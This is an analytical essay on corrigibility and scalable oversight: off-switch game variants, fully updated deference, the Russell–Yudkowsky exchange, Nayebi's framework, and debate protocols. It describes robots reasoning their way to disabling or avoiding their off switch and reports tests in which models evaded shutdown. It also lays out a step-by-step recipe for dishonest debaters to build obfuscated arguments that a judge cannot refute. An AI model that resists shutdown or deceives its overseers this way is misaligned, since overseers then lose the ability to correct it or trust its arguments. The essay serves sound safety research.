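The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. The robot doesn't know U, and has three choices:

- act at once, bypassing the off switch, which gives the human U;
- switch itself off, which gives her 0;
- defer, which means proposing the action and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is at least 0. Deferring therefore gives her whichever is larger, U or 0. Compared with the better of the other two choices, the robot expects to gain

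E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over everything the robot thinks U might be. The gain can't be negative. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average is at least as large as E[U] and 0. If the robot thinks U could be positive and could be negative, the gain is above zero.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts, it gets 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If it defers, it gets 6, which is 4 more, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one.

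Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision at rate e. She then allows the good action only 1 − e of the time and lets the bad one through e of the time, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

At e = 0.4 this equals 2, and the advantage of deferring is gone, because a robot acting on its best guess would also be wrong 40% of the time. When the good and bad outcomes are equally large, as here, the robot should defer exactly when the human is less likely to make a mistake than it is. A robot that is 95% sure of its action should stop deferring once the human's error rate passes 5%, and a completely certain robot shouldn't defer to anyone who ever makes a mistake.

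Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that conclusion. An autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, they point out, shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also use a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

σ² × (how steeply her chance of approving rises with U) − |μ| × (how often she overrules the robot's best guess).

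The robot has a stronger incentive to defer when it is more uncertain about U, and a weaker one when the human's decisions have little to do with U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. In this general version, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers can't get unlimited obedience by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more doubt than its evidence justifies produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their conclusion also states two limits of the model: the robot makes only one decision, and it can learn about U only from the human's use of the switch. Most later criticism concerns cases outside these limits.

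### Carey's faulty robots

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) asked what happens if the programmers have made a mistake. He built on a model from *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), in which a human recommends an action at each step and the robot decides whether to take it. He added a chance that the robot has the wrong reward function.

In Carey's games, a hidden number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10% of games, a sign error makes the robot use 2 + 52θ instead. The robot doesn't know that it could be faulty. Carey asks whether the human can give orders that lead to a positive result on average.

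- No switch. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human says. In half of these cases, or 5% of all games, the real value is −50. That costs 2.5 on average, and the human can never win more than 2.
- A switch the robot may ignore. The faulty robot sees no reason to obey, so the result is still negative.
- A hard-coded switch. Now the robot has to shut down when told. The human orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it heads for the risky one. She gets 1 in 90% of games and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.
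- A hard-coded switch that the robot can avoid. The faulty robot takes a route on which nobody can use the switch, and the losses return.
- A large reward for shutting down. The faulty robot shuts down, but so does the working one, and the human gets nothing.
- Compensation for shutting down. The robot receives whatever it would have expected from carrying on once it was within reach of the switch. If avoiding the switch costs it anything, it accepts shutdown and the average is 0.9 again. If avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit, perhaps because the robot can reuse the parts, it does so and the losses return.

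Compensation is a form of the indifference mechanism that Soares and his co-authors examined in 2015. It has a similar weakness, because whether it works depends on a trivial gain or loss.

The sign error has the same effect in the simpler game. The action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, but suppose the robot counts the bad case as +10 too. It then expects the human to stop it only by mistake. If it allows for a 1% error rate, it values deferring at 9.9 and acting at 10, so it acts. The real values are 5.9 for deferring and 2 for acting. If the human reaches for the switch, the robot will treat this as one of her rare mistakes. A robot whose prior (its beliefs before seeing any evidence) gives the bad case no probability would behave the same way.

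Carey acknowledges that none of this refutes the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct. He disputes the wider claim that value learning makes a robot corrigible.

One fair reply is that any method fails if people implement it wrongly, so assistance games shouldn't be rejected merely because a bug can break them. But Carey is comparing which mistakes each method survives, and people want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong. In Carey's games, the hard-coded switch works despite the sign error, as long as the robot can't avoid it, whereas the robot's own uncertainty doesn't help at all.

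Carey also considers a repair from *Should Robots be Obedient?*, in which the robot obeys for a trial period while checking whether its model predicts the human's orders, and keeps obeying if the predictions are poor. He imagines a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same name. It predicts perfectly that the human will choose "the action", so it passes the test and then performs the bad one forever.

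Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The robot should have no incentive to remove it and a small incentive to keep it. He thinks it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within CIRL. So despite the paper's title, he rejects only one particular way of getting corrigibility from CIRL.

### More rounds, costly questions and private information

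Even a robot without bugs may stop deferring if the game changes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a 2025 conference paper by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, credits Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with relaxing the assumptions, in 2022, that the game lasts one round and that asking the human carries no penalty.

Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions. The robot proposes one, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad, but the other might be good and there are 99 rounds left. It therefore disobeys, because it does better to stay on, do nothing this round, and propose the other action in the next. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this. If she still chooses "shut down", the robot can infer that it has nothing useful to offer, so it has no reason to stay on.

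The payoff lost by asking is harder to remove. In the earlier example, deferring gains the robot 4, so it will ask as long as it loses less than 4 by doing so. Once it is 95% sure, a perfect human's answer adds only 0.5, and the robot won't ask if it would lose more than that. This may be what people want from a household robot, since nobody wants to approve every mug it lifts. It is still a failure of strict deference, though a much milder one than Carey's, because the robot in the 100-round game doesn't go ahead with an action the human has rejected.

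Garber and colleagues drop the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In their example, an AI assistant writes code to delete some files. The user's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The code suits just one of the versions, with either equally likely, and only the assistant knows which. The table gives the value of running the code.

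| User's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This policy is worth 1 overall. If the assistant instead runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0, the policy is worth 1.75. So the assistant shouldn't always defer, even though the user is rational and both want the same thing.

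Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, an obvious repair, can make the assistant defer less often. Giving the assistant less information can have the same effect. At the extremes, the assistant can always defer if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human does.

This case refutes the claim that an assistant always defers to a rational human. It doesn't show that assistance games are bad for people, because the user benefits when the assistant doesn't ask.

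*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the game's assumption of an ideal reasoner. It uses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Neth then supposes that Rob sometimes hears "yes" as "no" and the reverse. Mishearing about 1.2% of the time would be enough to cancel the gain from asking.

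Neth also points out that the argument needs a robot that is certain it will update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Exact updating takes too much computation to be practical in general. A robot with any doubt about its own updating will, in some situation, do better to refuse free information. This refutes a guarantee that the robot always defers, but doesn't show how often such situations arise.

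### Fully updated deference, premise by premise

MIRI's best-known objection allows the robot to reason perfectly. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* starts with the case for accepting shutdown, which needs three premises:

1. The robot has several candidates for its true goal, and a rule for how evidence bears on them.
2. No single outcome is nearly the best for every candidate.
3. People's behaviour depends on which candidate is right, and people left to themselves would do fairly well by it.

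Scott Alexander illustrates this in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). A robot thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer screams and lunges for the off switch. That leaves red paperclips and yellow staples. If the robot splits its effort evenly between them, it achieves half of what is possible. It should shut down instead if people would then achieve 70% of what is possible, whichever of the two they want.

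But the robot has another option, which is to prevent the shutdown, find out what people want, and then pursue that at 100%. MIRI's objection adds four more premises:

4. The robot can learn which candidate is right while it stays on.
5. Once it knows, it will pursue that goal better than people would.
6. It can foresee all this now, so it has a reason to resist before it has learned anything.
7. Its rule will lead it to a goal far from what people really want.

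From premises 1 to 6 it follows that the robot resists shutdown, and premise 7 makes the resistance disastrous.

Arbital considers blocking premise 4 by convincing the robot that it can't learn the answer by watching people. But premise 3 requires people's behaviour to depend on the answer, so the robot can learn it by watching them. Without premise 3, the robot has no reason to hand control to people. And if some of its uncertainty can't be resolved, it will pursue the average of the remaining candidate goals, like a robot with a fixed goal.

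Suppose the robot in the off-switch game can learn U from another source, which reduces the payoff by c. Disabling the switch, learning U and then deciding is worth 6 − c, while deferring is worth 6 − 10e, where e is the human's error rate. If she never errs, the other source is no better than asking her. If she errs 5% of the time, the robot should disable the switch whenever c is below 0.5. But she is also better off in that case, because the robot learns her preferences correctly and makes fewer mistakes than she does. Disabling the switch harms her only if the robot learns the wrong thing, so the objection needs premise 7.

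Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had described the same option, warning in their conclusion that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this among the conditions on their result. MIRI was therefore criticising an extension of the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had never claimed to cover. The criticism is fair against anyone who offers uncertainty as a general solution to the shutdown problem, but presenting it as a refutation of the theorem would be a straw man.

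Arbital also limits the argument. A small difference between the robot's goal and people's goals may not lead to conflict if both goals have the same best outcome, if the robot's goal is a limited task, or if the robot would lose more by fighting than by giving way.

### The exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky

Alexander's post of 3 October 2022 includes replies by Russell and Yudkowsky. The two agree more than their tone suggests, partly because they often have different versions of the proposal in mind.

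Alexander had written that nobody knows how to make a modern AI play an assistance game. Russell objected that this is true only of deep learning, and that AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, is essentially an old-fashioned search program. Yudkowsky granted that people can train some powerful systems to pursue simple goals in a fully specified artificial environment, but said that nobody can make such a system pursue real paperclips rather than a webcam picture of them. At first, Alexander was describing deep-learning systems and Russell was describing AI in general, so both claims could be true. After Yudkowsky's concession, he and Russell were discussing the same kind of system, and the open question was whether its goals could extend to the real world.

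Part of that discussion is now out of date. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, the first scalable method for solving assistance games. It gave effective help in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. So people know how to do it with a learned system, though Minecraft is the sort of artificial environment that Yudkowsky's concession covers.

Russell next objected to Alexander's remark that value learning only moves the problem up a level, because programmers must specify the rule for learning values instead of the values themselves. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that this is progress towards an AI so good that nobody would need to stop it. But if the learning rule is wrong, he said, the AI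 will pursue the wrong goal and won't let anyone correct the rule. They were discussing different versions of the proposal, since Russell assumed a correct algorithm and Yudkowsky was asking what happens when the implementation is flawed.

Russell also argued that the AI would accept shutdown. It starts with vague beliefs about what people want and gradually narrows them down, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. Yudkowsky replied that the AI will stop asking once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can predict this in advance. On this point, both were describing an ideal Bayesian agent, one that updates its beliefs perfectly. They disagreed about what it would end up believing, and so about whether its starting assumptions were sound.

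Russell then applied the off-switch theorem to MIRI's extra option. He argued that continuing to watch and learn is itself an action, so the robot should propose it and let the human decide. It could skip this step only if it were certain of her answer. He also asked what the problem would be if watching were guaranteed to be harmless. He is right for an ideal agent with correct beliefs and a rational human. In the numbers above, learning from another source is worth no more than deferring when e = 0. But Russell was defending this ideal version, while Yudkowsky's objection was to a robot with a flawed learning rule, which may wrongly expect the human to interfere with a valuable plan.

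By the end they had identified this difference themselves. Russell said that MIRI's robot is completely certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its programmers had ruled out everything except three colours of paperclip. He added that if its goal were only 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule anyone can currently state would produce a goal so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about.

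Alexander declined to pick a winner. He thinks the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. That seems right, but it combines two questions. The first is whether uncertainty protects people against mistakes in the learning rule. Yudkowsky has the better argument on this, and Carey's sign error illustrates it. The second is how bad those mistakes would be, and neither he nor Russell gives much evidence about that. Russell assumes in his 99.9% figure that a small error in the goal causes a small loss, and Yudkowsky asserts that every rule anyone can state leads to ruin.

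### Nayebi's framework

One response to these problems is to reward the robot directly for deferring instead of relying on uncertainty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, scores the robot separately on deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects, and doing the task. The robot maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights that put the safety scores ahead of the task.

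Deferring scores +1 on the deference scale, and acting alone or switching itself off scores −1. Suppose the weights are 100 for deference, 50 for the switch, 30 for truth, 25 for side effects and 1 for the task, and that the task is worth between −10 and +10. Deferring then gains the robot 200, while not deferring could gain it at most 60 + 25 + 20 = 105 on truth, side effects and the task together. So it defers, however sure it is of its own judgement. Private information or an unreliable human doesn't change this.

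Fully updated deference isn't a problem in this one-round game, because the robot's incentive to defer doesn't shrink as it learns. But a robot that always waits for permission will lose time, and it can still do harm if the human approves bad actions. Nayebi proves that a robot can be corrigible but harmful on average, or beneficial but incorrigible. To show that his robot does no net harm, he has to assume that the human switches it off whenever its action looks worse than stopping, and that stopping isn't itself harmful on average.

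He also allows for mistakes in the scores. If the learned total is always close to the true one and the robot plans nearly perfectly, the probability of a safety failure in one round is at most a constant times the size of the errors. This limit is useful for small errors but not for one like Carey's. If a sign error reversed the deference score, the limit would be at least 4, whatever the weights, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

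In the abstract of the first preprint, dated 28 July 2025, Nayebi claimed "the first implementable framework for corrigibility" and described the remaining challenge as the "ordinary ML task" of getting suitable data and generalising from it. When he revised the preprint on 19 November 2025, he changed the claim to "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game" and cut the sentence about the remaining challenge. He kept the revised wording in the workshop version, presented in January 2026 and published in the proceedings on 3 February, so only the first preprint has the earlier wording.

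The claim in the July abstract is about building systems, so a critic could test it by trying to build one. The later abstract's claim is about a mathematical game, and a mistake in the proof would refute it but a failed attempt to build the system wouldn't. Readers could also misrepresent the result by quoting "complete formal solution to corrigibility" without the last four words.

The definitions changed as well. The July version's penalty for side effects compares the robot's action with a world in which nothing changes. The workshop version compares it with a world that keeps changing without the robot's involvement. A critic who found a fault in the July penalty would have to check whether the workshop version still has it.

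### When a result carries over

Failure in a toy model shows that a method will fail in the world only if the model is easier than the world in every way that matters. People often assume that it is when they argue that a method that fails in the model is bound to fail in the world, but that a proof in the same model means little because the world is harder. In the 100-round game, the robot disobeyed because the human couldn't say "wait". Real users can, so the model was harder than the world in that respect.

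A result from a toy model, whether it is a success or a failure, carries over to the full proposal under three conditions:

- every assumption that the result depends on is true of the full proposal;
- nothing that the model leaves out would change the outcome;
- success means the same thing in both.

Carey's failure meets these conditions well. It requires a system that decides whether to obey by consulting its own estimate of what is valuable, and that can't detect a mistake in that estimate. Making the world more complicated removes neither requirement and probably makes such mistakes more likely. The failure doesn't carry over to a system with a separate override that it can't avoid.

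The file-deletion example doesn't meet the last condition if the aim is to help the user, because the assistant helps by not deferring. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) raises a similar difficulty for arguments that robots with many different goals would resist shutdown. To support a warning about catastrophe, such an argument has to show that the robots would resist even when continuing to operate would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, so the argument needs further assumptions about what the robots want.

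Similar behaviour in a real system isn't enough to show that a toy result has carried over. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs, much like the robot that disables its switch. But when researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, by continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance disappeared. Clear instructions wouldn't stop a robot that resisted because it had calculated that shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goal. Thorstad concludes that the experiment is weak evidence that models resist shutdown when the request and the reasons for it are clear.

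Proofs about toy models carry over to real systems no more easily than failures do. The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot has correct beliefs, that the human is rational and knows at least as much as the robot, and that there is a single round in which the robot can ask the human without penalty. Nayebi's theorem does not require some of these assumptions, but it does require scores that accurately measure deference and truthfulness. If a developer promises that a system will always accept shutdown, a critic has to find only one realistic situation in which a failure carries over, while the developer has to show that the proof's assumptions hold in every realistic situation.

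## Repaired versions: how debate changed under criticism

Debate's first guarantee also depended on an assumption that no real system can meet. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE by listening to two debaters. Problems in PSPACE need only a moderate amount of memory but may take an astronomical number of steps to solve.

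The judge only has to check one step of the argument. Suppose the argument has about a billion steps and one of them is wrong. The debater who made it splits it in half, the opponent picks the half that contains the mistake, and they repeat this 30 times, until one step remains. The opponent has to know which half to pick every time, and the proof ensured this by assuming both debaters had unlimited computing power.

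Nobody expected real debaters to have that. Barnes and Christiano write in *Debate update* (2020) that they had hoped an AI system would have its own compact representation of a problem and could use it to find the mistake directly.

### Faults found in human trials

The simpler faults appeared first, in physics trials where Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Free-text debates didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

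One fault was that debaters could evade questions. In a debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice varied in density, and the dishonest one pretended not to understand and asked a new question. The researchers responded by dividing debates into rounds. Each debater makes a few claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the next round deals with a single objection. The judge decides the whole debate based on the last round.

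The new format made ambiguity a bigger problem. Debaters had only 250 characters for an argument, so a dishonest one could say something vague and later give it whichever meaning was convenient. The researchers addressed this with cross-examination, in which a copy of the debater is saved at each statement and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no record of which part of the argument has since been attacked. A dishonest debater must therefore either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent something definite to attack, or risk a contradiction. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers designed approximations, such as a game between teams of two. In theory, cross-examination also extended debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

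A dishonest debater could also keep a debate going forever by returning to the same question whenever they could choose the next topic. Under the later rules, a debater loses a small part of their score for choosing the topic.

Debate needed another change to discourage exaggerated confidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%, the claim will usually turn out to be true, and the exaggerated figure will look better than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters on how much evidence the outcome gives for one debater's figure over the other's. With a logarithmic score, the exaggerator scores 0.02 more than the honest debater when the claim is true and 5.3 less when it is false, which averages about 0.09 less.

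### Obfuscated arguments

Even with these tricks blocked, a harder problem remained, because a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen because it is extremely hard to factor. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a quick test which shows that it does, and backs this up with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and makes two claims:

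- RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. Splitting the range again doesn't help. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof has a wrong step that is impossible to identify. The judge sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists there is a mistake somewhere. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is nearly any step in the dishonest one.

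They didn't think that this case would defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that checking the proof that a primality test works is much easier than factoring, so an opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof is evidence that it is correct, while a failure to find factors is not evidence that the number is prime. A defender of debate who gives this answer is right about RSA-2048 but has only dealt with the example.

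The physics trials were the stronger evidence. Barnes and Christiano report that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and saw no way to tell them from honest ones. The honest arguments were also long and fragile, so those traits don't identify a dishonest one. Two honest arguments already had around 30 parts each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a part to favour the honest side. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 60 independent steps should be only about 55% sure that they are all correct.

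They also give a recipe for making such arguments:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would support your answer if it were false and everyone assumed it was true.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and implies your answer, then defend the subclaim in the same way.

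After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. By the earlier tests of generality, this recipe makes the objection much more serious than a single hard question would. It isn't a proof that the method works for every claim, and Barnes later said it might not, given fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know.

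The problem also affects iterated amplification, which splits hard questions up among AI assistants. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that either method could verify anything supported by an argument people could follow step by step, however long it was. Both methods depend on noticing when one of the pieces is bad. If nobody can direct the search to the bad piece, the only option is to check pieces at random. In an argument with a million steps and one mistake, 100 random checks would miss the mistake 99.99% of the time.

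"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. Limiting the debaters' computing power reduces the problems debate can settle from NEXP to MA, roughly those with proofs short enough to check directly. Irving and others had raised the general difficulty years earlier. The new finding was that people could often exploit it in ordinary language while sounding honest.

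### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid the problem is to keep arguments whole. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. This removes the assumption of unlimited computing power.

In return, the debaters have to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. For example, a system that submits a large software change would need to document how and why every piece of the code works. That is feasible for some tasks, but debate was originally attractive because nobody would have to write out the full argument.

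### Prover-estimator debate

A year later Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to splitting arguments up, but changed who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities. A round goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob gives the probability that each subclaim is true, and can make his estimates depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
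3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim for the next round.

The rewards come from checking Bob's consistency. If his probabilities for the subclaims don't fit the probability he gave the claim they support, Alice gains in proportion to the gap if she predicted its direction, and loses the same amount if she predicted the wrong one. In the final round, a human judgement replaces the consistency check. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so one late success can outweigh all of Alice's earlier losses.

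Suppose Alice is lying, and supports a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true for it to hold. One of them is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 90%. These figures are consistent, because he can add that if the first nine subclaims are true, the tenth must be false. Alice then picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. She would also gain nothing on average by saying that 90% is too high.

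This property, that a debater gains nothing by lying, is called soundness. Under the earlier rules, Bob had to find the false subclaim, but now Alice has to find it to gain anything, and she can't.

Completeness, the other half of the guarantee, means that an honest Alice can win. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, and Bob gives the same probabilities as before. Alice says 90% is too low and gains 0.1. Bob was completely wrong about the main claim, but he lost very little. If the argument had a million necessary steps, he could spread his error across all of them and lose about a millionth. The training signal would then be almost the same for this honest argument as for a dishonest one.

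Brown-Cohen and colleagues get completeness by assuming that the honest argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can cause only a small error about the main claim. The accompanying forum post, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), gives an example in which someone who is 90% sure of each subclaim should be about 95% sure of the main claim. This is possible when the argument rests on many separate pieces of evidence, but not when it is a chain of ten necessary steps. The post describes stability as necessary "for usefulness, but not for safety", since a dishonest debater still gets no reward for an unstable argument.

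Soundness also has conditions. It holds on average over many questions, so a lie can succeed on some of them. Bob needs about as much compute as Alice only if each round has few subclaims, because the compute he needs grows exponentially with their number. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to find him, because the procedure for constructing him requires the true answers. Alice and Bob must also have similar abilities. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the setting gives both debaters the same heuristics, and that some such condition is necessary.

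Another commenter asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as always finding pleasant claims more probable. Irving said such a bias could make even a complete check of the argument unsafe, before debate is used to shorten the check. He called it a big issue and expected it to matter when AI systems do safety research, since people like to believe that new safety schemes will work.

### Barnes's objection

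Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, commented under the forum post. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions up. She called the paper's title "a bit misleading" and believed the next version would have a different one. Irving replied that he agreed with her comment.

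Jacob Pfau, another researcher, asked Barnes why she wasn't more persuaded. He suggested she might already have known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, in which case the result would still be news to most people. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. Her 2020 post asked how to tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, and anyone can stop the dishonest ones by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in that post.

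The ten-subclaim example supports her. Bob can give the same probabilities whether Alice is honest or not, and he loses little either way. In the RSA case, the liar no longer gains, but an honest debater whose proof depends on many steps all being right can't gain much either. If the proof is short, the judge can read it without a debate.

Barnes described two remaining hopes. The first is that the problem is rare in practice, perhaps because most things that AI systems know have short, stable arguments for them. She thought her own human debaters might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. But she also thought exceptions were easy to find, such as a system that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. It may know what a sentence means but have no stable argument to offer a person. The second hope is a protocol that shows whether the debaters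 could find a flaw if there were one, which would distinguish the proof of the quick test from the claims about factors.

Pfau was discussing what the new protocol achieves, while Barnes was discussing what her original problem required. Her complaint about the title doesn't apply to the paper's abstract, which claims only to "mitigate" the problem under "certain stability assumptions".

### What the revision changed

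*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* kept its title and gained three authors in the revision of 23 July 2026, but the mathematics changed more. The earlier main theorem contained an error, now acknowledged in a footnote, and the revision uses a different definition of stability.

Under the 2025 definition, errors had to shrink from the subclaims to the main claim. If Bob's probabilities for the subclaims were off by less than ε, the resulting error about the main claim had to be less than ρε, with ρ below 1. Barnes had called this a strong requirement, because it excludes any argument in which errors accumulate. In the revision, ρ can be larger than 1, so errors may grow by up to that factor at each level. The reward an honest Alice can expect shrinks accordingly, to about 1/ρ^(d+1) with d levels below the original question.

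So a chain of ten necessary steps is no longer ruled out and has a ρ of 10. But at that value, the debate is no more efficient than picking steps at random. The new definition describes more exactly how inefficient debate is for fragile arguments without making it more efficient, and Barnes's objection applies to both versions.

### How much are extra votes worth?

The 2025 version also had a theorem about how stable arguments might arise. If every human judgement in an argument rests on enough independent pieces of evidence, a majority vote over that evidence makes the argument stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that their protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent.

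A forum note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, works out what happens when pieces of evidence are correlated. In its hypothetical example, they all rely on the same bad source, so on rare occasions they are all wrong at once, and otherwise they are all right. Checking the pieces one at a time reveals nothing unusual, and adding more of them doesn't help.

The author then asks whether this example is cherry-picked, a question that few critics put to themselves, and argues that it is the worst case for any given amount of correlation. No specialist had checked the note, but its main calculation is easy to redo. Suppose that there are s votes, each wrong with probability p, and that the errors of any two votes have correlation c. The variance of the share of wrong votes is

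p(1 − p) × (1 + (s − 1)c) / s.

For independent votes, c is 0 and the variance is p(1 − p)/s. So s correlated votes vary as much as

s / (1 + (s − 1)c)

independent ones. With c = 0.01, 100 votes are worth about 50 independent votes, 1,000 are worth 91, and no number of votes is worth more than 100. The note is right about this.

But two sets of votes with the same variance can differ greatly in how often the majority is wrong. Let each vote be wrong 10% of the time. With 100 independent votes, at least half of them would be wrong less than once in 10²² cases. With unlimited votes and a correlation of 0.01, the share of wrong votes has mean 0.1 and variance 0.0009. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can rise far above its mean, then gives a failure rate of at most

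0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.4²) ≈ 0.0056,

or about 1 in 180. The phrase "worth 100 votes" therefore greatly understates the possible damage.

The worst case, however, is a milder blind spot that misleads only half of the votes, or just over half. Each occurrence adds less to the correlation between votes, so the blind spot can occur more often at the same correlation. If all votes fail together or not at all, their correlation is 1. Making that blind spot rarer and adding independent errors can lower the correlation to 0.01, and the majority is then wrong about once in 900 cases. Calling this example extremal was therefore a mistake, and it understates the problem.

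The theorem also requires every piece of evidence to be far more reliable than 90%. Even with a complete blind spot, the vote is as reliable as a single piece of evidence, but it loses the extra reliability that voting was supposed to add, which a long argument with many such votes needs.

The author suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates and distrusting the vote if the correlation is too high, but admits that a patient adversary could build up a clean record first.

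The revised paper no longer contains the theorem criticized in the note. Its new definition of stability also allows for any correlation among Bob's errors. If every subclaim in a majority vote is true and each of his probabilities is off by at most ε, the chance of a wrong result is at most 2ε, however his errors are correlated. But this bound covers only errors in Bob's estimates. If ten studies all rely on the same faulty data, a person who accepts their majority verdict will still be wrong, so the author's worry still applies to the revised paper.

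### A simpler protocol for the same arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced Bob's probabilities with a choice. After Alice splits a claim into subclaims, Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim for the next round.

In one example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks a random paper from her two-thirds, he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of catching a lie. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single lie could change the answer, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the rules, he can reject that argument as too sensitive.

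ρ is 4 for the two-thirds majority and 50 for the bare majority. With five levels of 99 subclaims, Bob needs on the order of 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts to catch a lie in the two-thirds case, whereas the bottom level has about 9.5 billion subclaims.

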